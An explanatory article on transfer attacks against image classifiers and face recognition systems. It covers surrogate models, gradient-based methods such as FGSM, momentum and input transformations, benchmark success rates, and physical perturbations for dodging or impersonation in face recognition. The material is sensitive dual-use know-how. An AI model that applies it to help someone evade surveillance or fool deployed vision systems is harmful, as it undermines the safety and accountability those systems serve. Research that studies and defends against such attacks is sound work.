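# Transfer attacks on image classifiers: from a surrogate model to a physical object in front of a camera

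## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and black-box targets

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "stop sign" or "cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Since 2013 researchers have known that a small, deliberately computed change to a picture can make such a network return the wrong label, while a person looking at the picture notices little or nothing. Computing the change ordinarily requires full access to the network. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the change on a model they own, the surrogate model, and relies on it to mislead another model that they cannot inspect, the target model.

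### Pixels, scores and gradients

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this image size to benchmark more than a hundred transfer attacks. A classifier f is a function that turns an image's list of numbers into a short list of scores, one per label. The label with the highest score is the answer.

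The loss, written L(f(x), y), measures how wrong a classifier's output f(x) is for an image x with correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient, a list of slopes showing how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly.

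An attacker uses the same calculation but holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image. The result is 150,528 slopes, one for each brightness value. The loss rises if the attacker slightly raises a value with a positive slope or lowers one with a negative slope. Changing every value this way can increase the loss enough for the model to rank a wrong label first. But the calculation requires the model's parameters, so an attacker who doesn't have them can't do it directly on that model.

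An adversarial example is an image x′ that is close to a correctly classified image x but receives a different label. The difference between the two images is the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε limits its size. Researchers most often measure size by the maximum norm (ℓ∞), which is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each brightness value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 16/255, every value may change by up to 16 in either direction, or about 6% of the brightness range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136.

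Wang and colleagues describe a budget of 16/255 as common practice. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write the same budget as ε = 16 and note that a larger ε usually makes an attack more successful but the altered image less like the original. Success rates obtained under different budgets are therefore not comparable.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds.

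### What the attacker can get out of the target

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also recognises a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Black-box attacks fall into three kinds, depending on what the target returns.

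| Kind of attack | What the target returns | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | Scores for all labels, or for the top few | Permission to send many queries |
| Decision-based | The winning label only | Many queries, and usually a starting image that already gets the label the attacker wants |
| Transfer-based | Nothing | A surrogate model for the same or a similar task |

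In a score-based attack, the attacker submits slightly different versions of an image and compares the scores. With enough comparisons, the attacker can estimate the gradient without access to the model's parameters. Labels provide much less information, because most small changes to an image don't change its label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack as the first effective label-only method for complex natural images. The attack follows the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications by trying small random steps along it and discarding those that lead to a correct classification.

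The third kind relies on transfer alone. In the threat model of Awad and colleagues, the attacker sends the target no queries while computing the perturbation. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of someone who wants malware to pass a victim's filter but cannot test it against the filter first. A person walking past a surveillance camera is in much the same position, since the camera's operator does not give them the model's score.

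The categories in the table overlap. Some attackers use a surrogate to find a good starting point and then refine the image with queries, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. They also found that, with existing methods, extra information does not always help the attacker. Many commercial services return scores for only the top few labels, but just one attack in the survey explicitly addressed that case. Suya's group built a stronger one and allowed it 100,000 queries. It beat the existing attack but still mostly lost to a method that used the label alone.

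Their survey found another gap that affects how far one can trust published transfer rates. Most published transfer attacks use a surrogate whose training data closely resemble the target's. An outsider is more likely to have plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, and the survey found no transfer attack designed for that situation.

### How researchers discovered transfer

Attacks on classifiers are older than the current generation of neural networks. NIST traces them to work on spam filters in 2004 and to earlier theory. In 2013, two groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to find inputs that mislead classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported that the examples carried over from one network to another.

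Their clearest test used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. For every test image, they searched for roughly the smallest perturbation that misled the first network, then tested the second network on the perturbed images. The second network got 5.9% of them wrong, a small increase over its error rates of 2.1% on unaltered images and 2.4% on images with random noise of similar strength. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from an average of 0.062 to 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, keeping the direction of each, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the enlarged size. The directions therefore transferred between networks that had no training images in common, but a perturbation only just large enough to mislead the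 surrogate was usually too small to mislead the target.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a reason why such small changes work. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixel values, even though each value changes only by ε. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and if all the weights have equal size, they typically change the sum by only about εm√n. In an image of 150,528 values, the attacker's shifts would then have about 388 times the effect of random ones.

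Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave enough like this linear model for the same trick to work, and that perturbations transfer because different networks learn similar weights. They turned the idea into the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each component is positive or negative. The method is still used, but measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicted the theory's assumption that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region of a network.

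Up to this point an attacker needed either the target itself or a good set of training data for a surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the target could supply the missing labels. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them and returned only labels. To build a surrogate, which they called a substitute, they had the service label 150 other digits and trained on the results. They then altered these images in the directions where the surrogate's output changed fastest, had the service label the new images, and trained again. After six rounds the surrogate classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, well below the 94.97% that MetaMind reported for its own model. MetaMind's model still misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on the surrogate. When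 the team started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%.

Later that year, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did the same to models hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

The researchers had trained the hosted models themselves, on digits, through their own accounts, so these figures don't show that commercial image recognition was defeated. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google service learned from whatever data the customer uploaded, unlike Google's ready-made Cloud Vision product. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, a simple linear method that is especially easy to mislead. The perturbation budget was also large. An ε of 0.3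 is almost five times 16/255, and digits stay legible under it largely because they are close to pure black and white.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer in a harder setting, with large models and a large image collection. Untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted examples almost never kept their chosen label on the second model until the team attacked several surrogates at once, as an ensemble. Examples made this way also misled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose internals the team could not see.

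### How a face recognition model compares faces

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of labels, which suits animals and road signs better than people, because a face recognition system usually has to handle faces that were not in its training data. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) call this the open-set case in *FACESEC*, a framework for testing such systems. In the closed-set case, everyone the system must recognise appeared in training, so identifying a face is ordinary classification with names as labels.

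Open-set systems compare faces instead of naming them directly. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, describe the steps in a typical deployed system. A detector finds the face and software locates five landmarks on it. The software then rotates and scales the picture until the landmarks match a standard template, and crops it, commonly to 112 by 112 pixels. A network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that should come out similar for two photographs of one person and different for two people. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

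cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

In verification, such as unlocking a phone, the system compares the new face with one claimed identity. In identification, it searches a gallery of stored faces for the closest match. A watch list is a gallery of people an operator is looking for. Most passers-by are not on it, so the system raises an alert only if the closest match meets the threshold.

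Operators set the threshold by the false-accept rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The right threshold depends on the earlier processing steps. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested thresholds that researchers had copied from paper to paper and that were supposed to give a 1% false-accept rate. They found that the rate was 2.3% to 5.4% when the input was a whole photograph instead of an aligned crop.

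An attack on face recognition can aim at dodging or impersonation. In dodging, the attacker wants the similarity to their own stored picture to fall below the threshold. In impersonation, they want the similarity to a chosen other person's picture to rise above it. A threshold set too low therefore makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. Achieving one goal does not ensure the other, and Parlayıcı and colleagues cite black-box experiments in which successful impersonation did not guarantee a successful dodge. This is possible because an altered face can be similar enough to both people at once.

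The FACESEC experiments show how much a black-box attacker loses by not knowing the target. Tong and colleagues added computed stickers to photographs and tried to make a closed-set system built on FaceNet, a face recognition network, misidentify the person. The attack always worked when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. It worked 92% of the time when the attacker didn't know the training data, and 1% of the time when the attacker didn't know the architecture or didn't know either.

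They also concluded that open-set systems are more vulnerable to transfer. Their results for accessories support this. Glasses computed without any knowledge of the target succeeded against FaceNet 13% of the time in the closed-set test and 54% in the open-set test. But faint noise over the whole image succeeded less often in the open-set test (55%) than in the closed-set test (83%). Each rate is based on about 100 photographs, and the stickers and glasses existed only as edits to image files.

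### From the surrogate to the target system

When an attacker edits an image file, the perturbation only has to transfer from the surrogate model to the target model. In a physical attack, it must also remain effective after being made into an object and recorded by a camera. A printer or a piece of fabric reproduces its colours only roughly, the camera's distance, angle and lighting vary, and software crops and resizes the image before the target model receives it. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), adversarial makeup has proved difficult to transfer to real-world conditions, and many physical attacks on face recognition need special equipment or a fresh computation for each wearer.

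The target model is one part of the target system, which also includes cameras, tracking software, thresholds, other sensors and human reviewers. A wrong answer on one video frame does not change the outcome if the tracker has already matched the person in earlier frames, or if a guard recognises the face on the screen.

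## Computing a perturbation that does not overfit the surrogate

Raising the surrogate's loss as far as the perturbation budget allows may not raise the target's loss, because a perturbation that fits one model very closely may depend on details that other models don't share. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a model that fits its training images too closely and does badly on new ones. Researchers call both problems overfitting, and they have borrowed many of the remedies below from model training.

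### From one step to ten

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues spends the whole budget in a single step. But a gradient describes the loss only close to the image where the attacker computed it. Once every value has moved by 16/255, many of the slopes may have changed, and the step can overshoot. The iterated version, I-FGSM, takes T smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

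x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size α is usually ε/T, so ten steps under a budget of 16/255 are 1.6/255 each. The operator Π clips any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. Ten steps of this size can at most reach the limit, so clipping has an effect only if the attack runs for more steps of the same size.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues computes perturbations on ResNet-50. Ten-step perturbations fooled this surrogate on 99.6% of images and single-step perturbations on only 49.2%, but the single-step ones transferred better to other models. They fooled VGG-16, an older network, on 54.6% of images, compared with 36.5% for the ten-step ones. For a vision transformer, which has a very different design, the rates were 11.9% and 7.5%. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) describes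 the same pattern as a sign that plain iteration can overfit the surrogate.

Overfitting may not fully explain why FGSM transfers better than I-FGSM. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the maximum allowed, whereas in I-FGSM a value whose gradient keeps changing sign moves back and forth and may end up near its starting point. The benchmark fixes only the maximum change, so the two methods' perturbations can differ in size. Szegedy and colleagues found that enlarging a perturbation without changing its direction makes it transfer better, so some of FGSM's advantage could come from size alone.

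### The benchmark and its averages

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 photographs compatible with ImageNet (a large image collection with 1,000 labels). They set a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran untargeted attacks for ten steps. The undefended models were ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) and four vision transformers (which cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another). The team also tested five defences.

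An attack succeeds in this benchmark whenever the model's label is wrong, even if the model would also have mislabeled the unaltered photograph. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

The table gives percentages for six untargeted methods in the same columns. The mean is the average of the benchmark's individual rates for the seven undefended models other than the surrogate.

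| Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Mean of seven other undefended models | Benchmark's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
| Ten steps (I-FGSM) | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 27.7 |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 34.3 | 38.3 |
| Momentum and variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
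| Flat-region search (MEF) | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 77.5 |
| Transformed and perturbed copies (OPS) | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.5 | 91.2 |

The benchmark's average covers all 13 models, including the surrogate and the five defended ones. This makes weak methods look better, because almost every method fools the surrogate. Without the surrogate, ResNet-50, I-FGSM's average falls from 27.7% to 21.7%.

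### Momentum and variance tuning

I-FGSM uses each gradient once and then discards it. If the loss is bumpy, successive gradients can point in quite different directions, and the image follows the bumps of one particular model. The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

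Dividing by the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, gives each step's gradient the same weight however steep the loss is. The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and with the common choice of μ = 1 they don't fade at all. Suppose the scaled slopes for one pixel value are +3, +2 and −1 in three steps. I-FGSM raises the value twice and then lowers it. Momentum raises it all three times, because the running total is still +4 after the third step.

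Adding momentum to I-FGSM requires no extra gradient computations, yet in the benchmark it raised the success rate on VGG-16 by 21 points and nearly doubled the rate on the vision transformer. A variant based on Nesterov's optimisation method computes the gradient at the point where momentum is about to move the image, instead of at the current image. This variant raised the rate on VGG-16 to 66.5% but left the rate on the vision transformer almost unchanged at 15.4%.

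Momentum averages over the path the image has taken. Variance tuning also looks at the surroundings of the current image. It samples random neighbours x′ and measures how far their average gradient differs from the gradient at the image itself:

V(x) = E[∇L(f(x′), y)] − ∇L(f(x), y)

It then adds V(xₜ) to the current gradient before the momentum update. In Wang and colleagues' formula, this sum is the average gradient over the neighbourhood. A slope that exists at one point and vanishes a small distance away contributes little to this average, and such slopes are likely to be peculiar to the surrogate.

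The benchmark rate on the vision transformer more than doubled again, from 14.5% to 31.9%, but this time the gain required more computation. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reports 10 gradient computations per image for momentum and 200 for variance tuning, which samples 20 neighbours at each of the ten steps.

### Averaging over transformed copies

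People who train image classifiers routinely crop, resize and recolour their training pictures so that the model doesn't memorise them. The attacker can do something similar by transforming the image before it enters the surrogate. With N transformations T₁ to T_N, the update uses the average gradient

ḡ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(Tᵢ(x)), y)

Each gradient passes back through the transformation to the original pixels, so the attacker still changes only one image. Resizing a picture and then classifying it with f amounts to using a slightly different classifier, f(Tᵢ(·)). Averaging the gradients over many transformations therefore resembles attacking many related models, although the attacker has only one. Guo and colleagues call this model augmentation, by analogy with data augmentation in training.

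The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM, 2019) resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size before computing the gradient. Combined with momentum, it fooled VGG-16 on 71.0% of the benchmark images and the vision transformer on 27.5%. These rates are close to those of variance tuning, but DIM computes only one gradient at each step. A 2020 method that averages over several sizes reached 93.1% and 48.2%.

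Some transformations help much more than others. One method optimises the perturbation over shifted copies of the image, and saves time by blurring the gradient instead of computing it for each copy. Its success rates, 57.9% on VGG-16 and 15.3% on the vision transformer, were almost the same as those of momentum alone, though it did better against some defences. Admix, which blends in a small portion of an image from another category while keeping the original label, reached 79.9% and 32.5%.

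Later methods alter parts of the image separately. BSR cuts it into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, while DeCoWA warps it elastically. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduced L2T, which assigns a probability to each operation, draws combinations at every step and then adjusts the probabilities. These three methods fooled VGG-16 on 95% to 99% of images and the vision transformer on 54% to 63%.

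OPS, the method of Guo and colleagues, has by far the best untargeted results in the benchmark. It adds a random perturbation δ to the image, applies a random chain of one to four transformations, and averages the gradients over many such draws. In symbols, it looks for the x′ within the budget that maximises

E[ L(f(op(x′ + δ)), y) ]

where op is the chain of transformations. The random perturbations can be up to three times the attack's own budget. They are only a device for computing the gradient, and the finished image still stays within ε.

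Averaging gradients over transformed images improves success rates, but the reason is not fully settled. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) notes that most explanations concern the variety of the transformed images, and that researchers have paid less attention to how the first stages of the surrogate represent them. If that representation matters, two transformations that look very different to a person might still produce nearly the same gradient, and averaging the two gradients would help little.

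### Attacking features inside the network

The methods so far all raise a loss computed from the surrogate's final scores. A network computes those scores in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers, called features. Features in the middle of a network may respond to an animal's fur or the rim of a wheel. Separately trained networks are more likely to share such features than to combine them into scores in exactly the same way, so some attacks target the features instead of the scores.

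The Intermediate Level Attack starts from a finished adversarial example and enlarges the difference it makes to the features at one layer. The Feature Importance-aware Attack is more selective. It randomly masks parts of the image many times and averages the gradient with respect to each feature, which gives the feature a weight wᵢ. A feature that supports the correct label however the image is masked gets a large positive weight. The attack then looks for the image that minimises

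Σᵢ wᵢ · Fᵢ(x′)

where Fᵢ(x′) is the value of feature i. Averaging over masked copies serves the same purpose here as averaging over transformed copies, since it suppresses weights that depend on accidents of one image and one model.

In the benchmark, the Intermediate Level Attack fooled VGG-16 on 68.7% of images and the importance-aware attack on 71.2%, both well above the momentum attack. Against the vision transformer, they scored 12.8% and 12.6%, a little below momentum. Features that two convolutional networks share are evidently less useful against a transformer. The strongest feature attack, BFA, separates the features that support the correct label from those that count against it. It reached 94.1% on VGG-16 and 52.7% on the vision transformer.

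Feature attacks also require the attacker to pick a layer. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, criticise some of these attacks for requiring a search for the best layer. An attacker who cannot test anything on the target has to choose the layer using other models and assume that it will also work on the target.

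### Looking for flat regions of the loss

I-FGSM looks for an image with high surrogate loss, without checking whether nearby images also have high loss. Qin and colleagues argue that a narrow peak is a poor place to stop, because a slight change in the model's parameters can shift the peak away from the image and leave its loss low. The same shift would make little difference on a broad plateau. If the target is roughly an altered version of the surrogate, an image on a plateau should therefore transfer better.

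Their method, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), looks for an image whose worst neighbour still has a high loss:

max over x′ of  min over ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ of  L(f(x′ + n), y)

At each step, the attacker first finds the small change n that most weakens the attack, then improves x′ with that change in place. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced PGN, which instead subtracts a penalty for steep gradients near the adversarial example. The penalty improved transfer with and without momentum.

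Qiu and colleagues sample points around the adversarial example and maximise the average loss minus a multiple λ of its standard deviation:

E[L] − λ · σ(L)

As the search proceeds, most random points end up with similar losses and become uninformative. The method therefore first moves each sampled point towards a lower value of the objective. Finding the direction would normally require an extra gradient for each point, but the method reuses gradients from earlier steps. It was first called neighborhood conditional sampling and later maximin expected flatness (MEF), its name in the benchmark.

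Qiu and colleagues show that RAP is the special case with a single sampled point, and that PGN is approximately the case with a very small neighbourhood. The loss in such a neighbourhood varies mainly because of its slope, so penalising the variation is nearly equivalent to penalising the slope.

To test whether flatness correlates with transfer, they ran nine attacks on 100 images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they found a rank correlation of about −0.9 between success on other models and each of two measures of unevenness. This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because average success rose from 58% to 94% between the least and most transferable attacks, while the standard deviation of the loss fell by less than 4%. RAP also found flatter regions than PGN by one measure but transferred less well, at 80% against 89%. Flatness may partly explain why these attacks transfer,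 but the nine attacks also differ in several other ways, so this comparison can't show how much flatness contributes.

### Trained generators

All the methods above solve a new optimisation problem for every image. A generator is instead a separate network that takes an image and returns an adversarial version in one pass. The attacker trains it on many images until the surrogate misclassifies its outputs, and then needs no gradients to attack a new image. Training on many images keeps the generator from overfitting to any one of them, but it can still overfit the surrogate.

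LTP trains a generator to change a classifier's features as much as possible. It fooled VGG-16 on 99.8% of the benchmark images and the vision transformer on 53.5%. Other generators did much worse, including one that edits gradients during training, which reached 90.1% on VGG-16 and 18.1% on the vision transformer.

### Why a chosen label is so much harder

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label y with a chosen label y* and lowers the loss instead of raising it:

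xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y*)) )

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones, although the formula changes only slightly. With 1,000 labels, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any of the 999 wrong ones, so it can transfer even when the two models make different mistakes. A targeted attack transfers only if both models predict the same wrong label, the one the attacker chose.

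Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, explain the difference between untargeted and targeted perturbations by the images each model has learned to recognise. An untargeted perturbation only has to push a picture of a tree frog away from what tree frogs usually look like, where most models become unreliable. To make several models classify the picture as corn, a perturbation has to bring it closer to what corn looks like. In their example, which doubles the budget to 32/255 to make the change visible, corn-like features appear on the frog.

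A bound by Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, shows where overfitting enters. Leaving out a minor term, it has the form

error on the target ≤ error on the surrogate + largest disagreement between any two good classifiers

Error here means failing to get the chosen label, and both quantities on the right refer to the adversarial images. An ordinary attack reduces only the surrogate's error, and once that is near zero, further optimisation does not reduce the disagreement between models. The bound suggests minimising this disagreement too, although it assumes the worst possible pair of classifiers and so may greatly overstate the error on any particular target. Zhao's group trained a generator, M3D, against two surrogates while also retraining the surrogates to disagree about its images as much as possible.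 In the benchmark, M3D obtained the chosen label from VGG-16 on 89.2% of images and from the vision transformer on 32.5%.

Zhu and colleagues point out that such generators typically need a separate network for every label the attacker might want, which would mean training 1,000 networks for ImageNet.

The benchmark's targeted tables have no rows for I-FGSM, momentum or variance tuning, but several transformation attacks appear in both settings. The table gives their success rates in per cent.

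| Attack | VGG-16, any wrong label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoWA | 98.7 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 7.2 |
| BSR | 96.8 | 27.2 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| L2T | 95.1 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 41.5 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 19.7 | 90.6 | 13.0 |

Targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and untargeted attacks for ten, so the gap between their success rates would probably be wider with equal steps. The extra steps may explain why L2T's targeted rate on Visformer, another of the transformers, is higher than its untargeted rate (93.6% against 88.0%), even though every image that receives the chosen wrong label also counts as an untargeted success.

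OPS leads the untargeted results, but in the targeted ones it falls behind L2T on every undefended model. It obtained the chosen label from the surrogate itself on only 84.4% of images, while DeCoWA, BSR and L2T all reached 100%, so an attack can apparently also fit its surrogate too loosely. One possible reason is that OPS averages over such heavily altered copies that no perturbation within the budget can produce the chosen label on all of them. Its overall targeted average is still a respectable 37.7%, mainly because of its results on defended models.

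Feature attacks lose even more when they must produce a chosen label. BFA's success on the vision transformer drops from 52.7% to 1.0%, and even on the surrogate it obtains the chosen label only 24.8% of the time. Erasing the features of the correct label does little to push the model towards one particular wrong label. Another attack, which optimises the whole image together with a random crop, reached the chosen label on 100% of images on the ResNet-50 surrogate, but on only 6.2% on VGG-16 and 0.9% on the vision transformer.

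The loss function is part of the difficulty. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the chosen label's score is −(1 − p), where p is the probability the surrogate already gives that label. As p approaches 1, the slope approaches zero, so the attack loses its main signal once it fools the surrogate, even though it may not yet fool other models. The Logit attack (2021) instead maximises the chosen label's raw score, an objective whose slope with respect to that score is constant. This lets the attack keep making progress over hundreds of steps, but doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the benchmark it reached 22.8% on VGG-16 and 2.4% on the vision transformer.

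In Wang and colleagues' tests, L2T, a transformation attack borrowed from the untargeted setting, has a higher success rate than Everywhere Attack on all eight undefended models. The other three attacks designed for the targeted setting have lower average success rates than BSR, DeCoWA, L2T and OPS. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that transformation attacks designed for the targeted setting generally beat borrowed ones and that Everywhere Attack is the best.

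### Newer methods, older baselines and computing cost

Many newer methods don't improve on older ones, which may be the benchmark's most useful result. AI-FGTM (2022) fooled VGG-16 on 52.9% of images, compared with 57.9% for the momentum method (2018). AdaMSI-FGM (2024) reached 64.6% on VGG-16 and 15.1% on the vision transformer, well below variance tuning (2021). Among the transformation attacks, MaskBlock (2025) reached 64.3% and 17.0%, worse than DIM (2019).

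Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons. Some papers left out strong earlier methods of the same kind, and several compared a transformation attack with gradient methods, which often do worse. The lead author helped invent variance tuning, one of the baselines that newer methods fail to beat, so an independent repetition would be useful. But the benchmark does not simply promote the team's own work, since OPS and MEF come from other groups.

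Small choices in the set-up can also change the results. Updated versions of the ResNet models in a standard software library are harder to attack than the originals that many papers used. Some researchers test adversarial images held in memory as decimal numbers, but an image file normally stores whole brightness levels. Steps of 1.6 levels produce fractional values, so saving the image changes the perturbation slightly. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing them.

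The choice of surrogate also matters. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) modelled the attacker's options as a game. Letting the attacker choose defended surrogates as well as undefended ones more than doubled the expected loss of accuracy on ImageNet.

Combining methods helps less than their separate results suggest. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, Qiu and colleagues measured success rates of 67.4% for DIM, 88.2% for their own method and 90.3% for the two together. Adding the shifted-copies method to their own lowered the rate from 88.2% to 83.4%. This may be because the methods correct much of the same overfitting.

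The benchmark's tables show success rates without the number of gradients behind them, although these differ enormously. Using Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 again, Qiu and colleagues report both:

| Method | Gradient computations per image | Success on ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 55.3 |
| Variance tuning | 200 | 70.0 |
| RAP | 3,100 | 81.2 |
| PGN | 400 | 86.2 |
| Neighborhood conditional sampling (early MEF) | 200 | 88.2 |

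More computation therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer, though within a single method it usually helps, up to a point. OPS needs T · (Nₚ · Nₑ + 1) gradients, where Nₚ is the number of transformations and Nₑ the number of random perturbations at each of T steps. Guo and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer, with ResNet-18, a smaller network, as the surrogate. It succeeded on 58.7% of images with 260 gradients, 71.2% with 1,010 and 76.3% with 9,010, so the last 8,000 gradients added about five percentage points. When computation is limited, DIM and its multi-size successor beat OPS using a similar amount.

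Computing 9,010 gradients per image is an obstacle for research, because 1,000 images require about nine million. But an attacker who needs only one image can compute all 9,010 on their own computer.

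## Which surrogates work, and why perturbations transfer at all

The attacks in the previous section all start from a given surrogate. How well a perturbation transfers depends heavily on the choice of surrogate, and three small linear models are enough to show why.

Suppose each model computes a score by taking a weighted sum of three pixel values and adding a constant, and gives the correct label whenever the score is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε = 0.5. Surrogate A has weights (2, −1, 1) and scores the image 0.8. The target has weights (1, −2, −1) and scores it 1.2.

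To lower A's score as far as possible, the attacker moves each value by 0.5 against the sign of A's weight, so the first value goes down, the second up and the third down. A's score falls by 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 2, and A now gives the wrong label. The target's score changes by −0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = −1, which leaves it at 0.2, so the target still gives the correct label. The attack doesn't transfer because lowering the third value reduces A's score but raises the target's.

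The attacker adds surrogate B, with weights (1, −1, −2) and a score of 1.0. The two surrogates' weights average (1.5, −1, −0.5). The third component is negative, so the attacker raises the third value instead of lowering it. The target's score now falls by 2, the most the budget allows, and all three models give the wrong label.

| Model | Weights | Original score | After the step computed on A | After the step computed on A and B |
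|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | (2, −1, 1) | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Surrogate B | (1, −1, −2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Target | (1, −2, −1) | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Using B alone would have led to the same perturbation, since its weights have the same signs as the average. But an attacker who can't test anything on the target can't know that B is the better surrogate. Averaging removes the need to choose, though the resulting perturbation affects A less than one made from A alone.

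### Overlapping subspaces and shared features

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) explained transfer geometrically. Many different perturbations mislead any one model, and together they fill a region around the image. A perturbation transfers if it lies where the regions of two models overlap. In the linear example, there are eight ways to move all three values by the full 0.5. Three mislead A, and only one of those also misleads the target. The step computed on A is one of the other two, because it lowers A's score the most, so it does not transfer.

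For networks that classify digits, Tramèr's group found that adversarial examples occupy regions extending in about 25 independent directions. The more directions a region extends in, the more likely it is to overlap with the corresponding region of another model. The group also constructed tasks on which perturbations did not transfer, so two models can both be accurate without sharing weaknesses. The geometry describes the overlap but doesn't explain why separately trained networks would have it.

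*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a reason why perturbations transfer between networks. Photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. People barely notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that improves its predictions. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them will mislead both.

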